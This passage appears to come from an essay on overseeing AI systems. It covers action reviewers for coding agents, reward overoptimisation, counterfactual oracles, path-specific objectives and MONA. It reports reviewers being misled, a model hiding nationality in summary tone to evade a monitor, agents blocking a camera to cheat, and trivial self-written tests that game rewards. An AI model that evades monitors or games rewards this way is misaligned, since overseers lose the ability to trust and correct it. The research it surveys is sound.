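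OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex reviews only actions that would take the agent outside a restricted area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it receives the planned action and recent context. If that context includes the agent's own explanations, they could sway the reviewer, which Anthropic tried to prevent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the restricted area in a sample of OpenAI's internal use. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

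Neither arrangement confines knowledge of people to the screener. The agents learned from human text, and each company checks its agent with another of its own general-purpose models. The published error rates therefore show how well a screener can resist a system that already understands people, but provide little evidence about how it would perform against a system that doesn't.

Both companies also send a blocked agent the reason for the refusal, so that it can look for a safer way to continue. At a 99.1% approval rate, a verdict carries only about 0.07 bits of information. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer saw 720 and refused seven. The 720 verdicts would carry about 53 bits in total, while seven written reasons of 300 letters each could carry about 2,100 bits.

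Both companies limit how long an agent can keep trying. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI stops a run after repeated refusals and watches for attempts to game the reviewer. Refusals without reasons would reveal much less to the agent, but Codex would probably have to interrupt its user more often. With reasons, it finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the refusals it receives.

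## What the systems are optimised for

The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their coding agents only allow or block an action. A city could likewise use its approval screener only to accept or reject finished designs. It could also have the screener pick the highest-scoring design out of a thousand, or train the proposing system to score well. The screener makes the same errors in each case, but these uses differ in how strongly they select for designs that it overrates.

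### Filtering, selecting and training

One way to measure the search is by how far it moves the chosen designs from those the proposing system would have produced without it. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, expressed in nats. It is the average, over the chosen designs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the search made each design.

If a filter passes a share p of all designs, each surviving design is 1/p times as common among the survivors as it was before, so the shift is ln(1/p). A screener that passes 95% of designs shifts the output by only 0.05 nats. A screener that passes 12 of 3,000 designs, one for each planner, shifts it by ln 250, or 5.5 nats.

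For picking the best of n proposals, rank every design the system might produce by predicted approval, and let u be a design's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

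shift ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The shift is smaller if designs often repeat or tie. For example, if a system can produce only ten designs, all equally likely, picking the best of 1,000 shifts its output by just ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A strict filter is also a form of selection, since passing 12 designs out of 3,000 shifts the output about as far as picking the best of 680.

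Picking the best of n designs can make any given design at most n times as likely as it was. If the proposing system writes a deceptive report once in a million attempts, picking the best of 1,000 attempts will select a deceptive report at most once in a thousand times.

Training can exceed this limit. Suppose developers train the system to imitate its winning designs, then pick the best of 1,000 again. If the deceptive report outscores everything else, it now makes up about one in a thousand of the system's designs, so it has a 63% chance of appearing among the next thousand and winning. After one more round of training and selection, it would win almost every time. The language model described earlier, which learned to encourage gamblers, went through similar repeated rounds. Retraining on everything that a lenient filter passes has a much smaller effect. At a 95% pass rate, ten rounds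 make a design at most 1.7 times as likely.

### When predicted approval stops tracking quality

*Overoptimisation* means pushing predicted approval so high that it stops tracking real approval or actual preferences. The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold score.

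The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the gain is gone once the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

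Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than selection did to reach the same score, so a shift of 6 nats under one method is not equivalent to a shift of 6 nats under the other.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a design's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. Quality then rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. For quality to fall, the largest errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring designs, as they would be if a few designs scored well because they exploited the predictor.

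The gold model stands in for people's approval, so the experiment measures only how far predicted approval differs from real approval, not how far approval differs from actual preferences. A perfect predictor of the planning office's verdicts would pass this test at any n, even if the designs it selected became steadily more flattering and less useful.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in newer methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the pattern.

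*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout. The paper proposes finding the best n from examples that have both predicted and true scores. For the city, planners would carefully study a sample of designs, and selection would use the n at which their verdicts peak.

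Another remedy is to distrust scores for unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that selection goes wrong when it finds outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Under its pessimistic selection rule, quality kept improving as n grew, whereas under ordinary best-of-n selection it rose and then fell. The rule should help against strange designs that the predictor overrates by accident, but it is less promising against flattery, which is familiar to any predictor trained on human judgements.

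How much optimisation a predictor can bear also depends on how much it has learned from people. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the predictor and K is the permitted divergence in nats. Whichever term is smaller limits the gain. More data helps very slowly, since doubling a gain limited by data means raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

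Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the formula when the labels were noisy. The precise formula is therefore uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse. Nobody has tested the law with human judges or by training a language model against the predictor.

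The theory also suggests setting K at about ln(pM), where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Suppose the planning office has made 3,000 comparisons and 1% of the designs in them would suit the present job. K is then ln 30, or 3.4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 80. This is only a rough guide because the theory does not specify constant factors, but it suggests that the predictor is not reliable enough for picking the best of 1,000.

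### Advice judged as if people had accepted it

Limiting the search reduces the damage from a bad objective. Several proposals instead change the objective so that manipulation earns nothing. Drexler discusses one for AI advisers, without claiming to have invented it. Suppose an adviser can offer the city an honest plan worth 10 points if the city builds it, or a flattering plan worth 8. The planning office would accept the honest plan 60% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. An adviser rewarded for results expects

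honest plan: 0.6 × 10 = 6

flattering plan: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

and so learns to flatter. Drexler proposes scoring the results on the condition that the client follows the advice. The honest plan then wins by 10 to 8. Making a plan more acceptable no longer improves its score, so the adviser gains nothing from knowing what impresses the planning office.

Leaving rejected plans out of training does not remove the reward for appeal. Simple methods of learning from reward strengthen a behaviour each time it earns a reward, in proportion to the amount. If the adviser submits each plan 100 times, the honest one earns 600 points in total and the flattering one 720, the same as if every rejection had scored zero. Developers would have to divide each reward by the plan's chance of acceptance, which restores totals of 1,000 and 800, or score every plan in a simulation that assumes acceptance. An approval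 predictor could supply the chance of acceptance, and so help remove the reward for appeal, as long as its estimates were accurate.

Drexler also recommends offering clients several options with different costs, benefits and risks. The options should be efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest. The city can then decide how much noise it will tolerate for a faster line, and the adviser has no reason to distort the estimates to steer the choice.

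An objective that doesn't reward persuasion still includes a measure of good results, which a capable adviser may exploit. For example, a transport network scored on average journey time could improve its score by closing the slowest stops. Drexler accepts that avoiding such plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about objectives based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective of this kind will tend to do worse than one acting at random, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In their model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem's conditions may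 not hold in the real world, but it is a reason not to treat conditional advice as a complete solution.

### Acceptance as evidence, and the return of appeal

Drexler's argument rests on the premise that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is. This is true if acceptance reveals nothing about the world, but it can be false when the people who accept or reject a plan know something the adviser does not.

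Suppose a surface tram is worth 10 on any ground, while a tunnel is worth 14 on firm ground and nothing on soft ground. The adviser assigns a 30% chance to firm ground. The planning office has a survey that shows whether the ground is firm, and it will accept the tunnel only if it is. Every accepted tunnel is then worth 14, so the adviser proposes the tunnel, although the office will reject it 70% of the time. The adviser also gains from proposals that people accept only when conditions are already favourable, such as one so expensive that only a city with a large surplus would agree to it. It still has a reason to influence acceptance, but now it aims to make acceptance more selective.

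Developers could instead score each plan as if the city had to build it whatever the survey found. The tunnel is then worth 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, and the adviser correctly ranks the tram higher. But this ignores what the office knows. If the adviser offers both plans, the office can choose the tunnel on firm ground and the tram on soft ground, for an expected value of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2. Drexler's menu of options therefore lets clients use what they know, as well as helping those with unclear preferences.

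The approval screener can select for flattery even if the proposing system is not optimised to flatter anyone. If the screener passes only designs with predicted approval of at least 75%, it will reject the honest plan and pass the flattering one. Lowering the threshold does not help if the screener then picks the design with the highest predicted approval. Among 1,000 reports, some will be flattering by chance, and the screener will pick one of those.

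This selection can then affect training. In Drexler's outline of an AI design service, designs that pass screening and beat their competitors go into use, and experience with them informs later designs. If the screener favours appealing designs, later systems will learn from a record that over-represents them. Developers would produce the same effect, even without training on the screener's verdicts, if they kept whichever version of the proposing system passed most often.

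Using the screener only to reject serious defects, or showing it a plain list of routes, costs and journey times, would weaken this selection for appeal. But either measure would also make the screener less useful for narrowing thousands of designs to a few.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

With conditional advice, a report can also affect results after the city has accepted it. An enthusiastic forecast might attract passengers and so make itself come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) addresses this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

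The counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the developers give it a reward of zero, switch it off and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the true figure F and scores the answer o. The score might be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Because only unread answers count and the oracle has no advance information about whether its answer will be read, its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The objective therefore excludes any effect of the answer on its readers.

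Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with an oracle, a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle published 6, the company earned 7.8. The oracle's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because they gave the profit each company would have earned if no prediction had been published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would settle on 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it had raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

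The main drawback is that each question needs an answer that a machine can check without anyone having read the prediction. A forecast of next month's passengers on an existing tram line qualifies, since the ticket machines will count them anyway. A forecast for an unbuilt tunnel would qualify only if the city were willing to build the tunnel without reading the forecast. Feedback is also rare. If the city requests one forecast a month and hides 1% of them, it will wait about eight years on average for a single training example.

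*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system hides answers only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away a real answer. The result depends on how accurately that imagined world represents what would happen without the answer.

An approval screener is unusually well suited to the original design. If planners see its scores, a high score may sway them towards the approval it predicts. The office could hide the scores on a random 5% of designs and train the predictor only on those verdicts. It would lose little by doing so, because the planners would have judged these designs anyway. This would stop the screener from earning rewards by influencing the planners, but a proposing system could still influence them through its reports.

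Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list of harmless options. People read its answers, so it suits questions whose best answer doesn't change once people know it. They warn against combining such oracles before checking each one's answer. Two five-bit messages may each be safe, but together they allow 1,024 possible messages, some of which may be unsafe.

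### Leaving people's beliefs out of the calculation

Path-specific objectives apply a similar idea to systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be like and deliberate influence could easily harm it. People's political beliefs are an example. Developers draw a diagram of how an action leads to reward and cut every path that runs through the delicate part. They then calculate the reward as if that part had developed as it would have after a default action.

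In the transit case, the planning office's opinion could count as delicate, and the default could be a plain two-page summary. If the office would accept either plan 60% of the time after reading such a summary, the honest plan scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the flattering one 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The flattering report still sways the office, but the proposing system gets no credit for that. It also gets no credit for changing the office's mind with a sound argument, so it has less incentive to explain its plan well.

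Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its training calculates every reward as if the person had stayed put. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

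The method requires a causal diagram, a moral decision about what is delicate, and a way to observe or estimate whatever is delicate, which is difficult for beliefs. When effects unfold over several steps, developers cannot get the necessary quantities from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. The required model of people could be part of the training process, and the system making proposals need not have access to it.

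Removing an incentive does not guarantee a good result. In a simulated news service, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

A system can also mislead people by accident. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) describes a simulated kitchen in which a robot on its way to the oven knocks over a wet-floor sign, and a person who can no longer see the warning slips. The robot had no incentive to deceive. It avoided the accident only when its objective included the person's welfare and its calculations took account of what the person could see. The experiments were very small, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand, but they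 illustrate a drawback of withholding human models. A proposing system that knows nothing about its readers cannot notice when it has misled them, even though it has no reason to do so.

### Approval one step at a time

Some manipulation takes several steps. A proposing system might first persuade the planning office to measure service by average waiting time, and later submit a network that does well on average but strands the nurses at midnight. Either step alone would gain it little. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step when the second succeeds, even if nobody notices the connection.

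*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that connection. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect the score. The system can still learn to take preparatory steps, but only ones whose purpose the overseer understands and approves of. Rohin Shah, who argued for close oversight in the 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, is the paper's senior author.

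MONA was tested in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not written.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its own summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. Otherwise identical Welsh and English applicants received noticeably different descriptions of their finances. With MONA, the model did not do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

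The third setting was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. The researchers released results for a neural network agent, which cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA.

The drawback of MONA is that the system cannot learn good strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

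The problems MONA leaves in place are more serious for approval screening. It doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a flattering report on a tunnel, and the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. MONA would stop the proposing system from manipulating the planning office over several months, but could still reward it for hiding a cost in an appendix today. Approval of individual steps is also process-level feedback, so it teaches the system about the overseer. MONA therefore fits Shah's preference for close oversight better than Kumar and Garrabrant's wish to keep human models out.

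The approval must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality signals returned. Training on data about how past networks performed would help an approval predictor detect stranded nurses, but a predictor that simply forecasts outcomes could reward a plan for succeeding in ways nobody understands. The safer version predicts whether people would think the step sensible before seeing the result, but it repeats their oversights.

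Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera setting with a learned one. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have been undertrained. An agent that rarely does anything useful is poor evidence that learned approval prevents cheating. The learned overseer was also trained on examples of cheating, which developers can supply only for tricks they already recognise.

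### Competition for appealing advice

All these objectives depend on somebody wanting to use them. Drexler warns that if developers compete and their success is measured by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful. He compares such advice to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and to food that stimulates the appetite at the expense of health. This can happen without any system being trained to manipulate people, because the market selects for appealing advice.

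This could happen quickly. Suppose an honest vendor and a flattering one start with equal shares of the market for transit plans, and each year their shares change in proportion to how often clients accept their plans. If clients accept 60% of the honest vendor's plans and 90% of the flattering vendor's, the ratio of the flattering vendor's share to the honest one's grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, and the flattering vendor has 88% of the market after five years. Real clients might notice that the flattering plans disappoint them, but that could take much longer than five years, because a transit network takes many years to build and even longer to judge.

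Drexler expects that effective countermeasures will also need AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences. That remedy will make anyone worried about systems that have learned how to influence people uncomfortable. Cities could take a more modest step and choose vendors by the average performance of the networks they have built, instead of by how many councils have accepted their plans. On average performance, the honest vendor in the example scores 10 and the flattering one 8.
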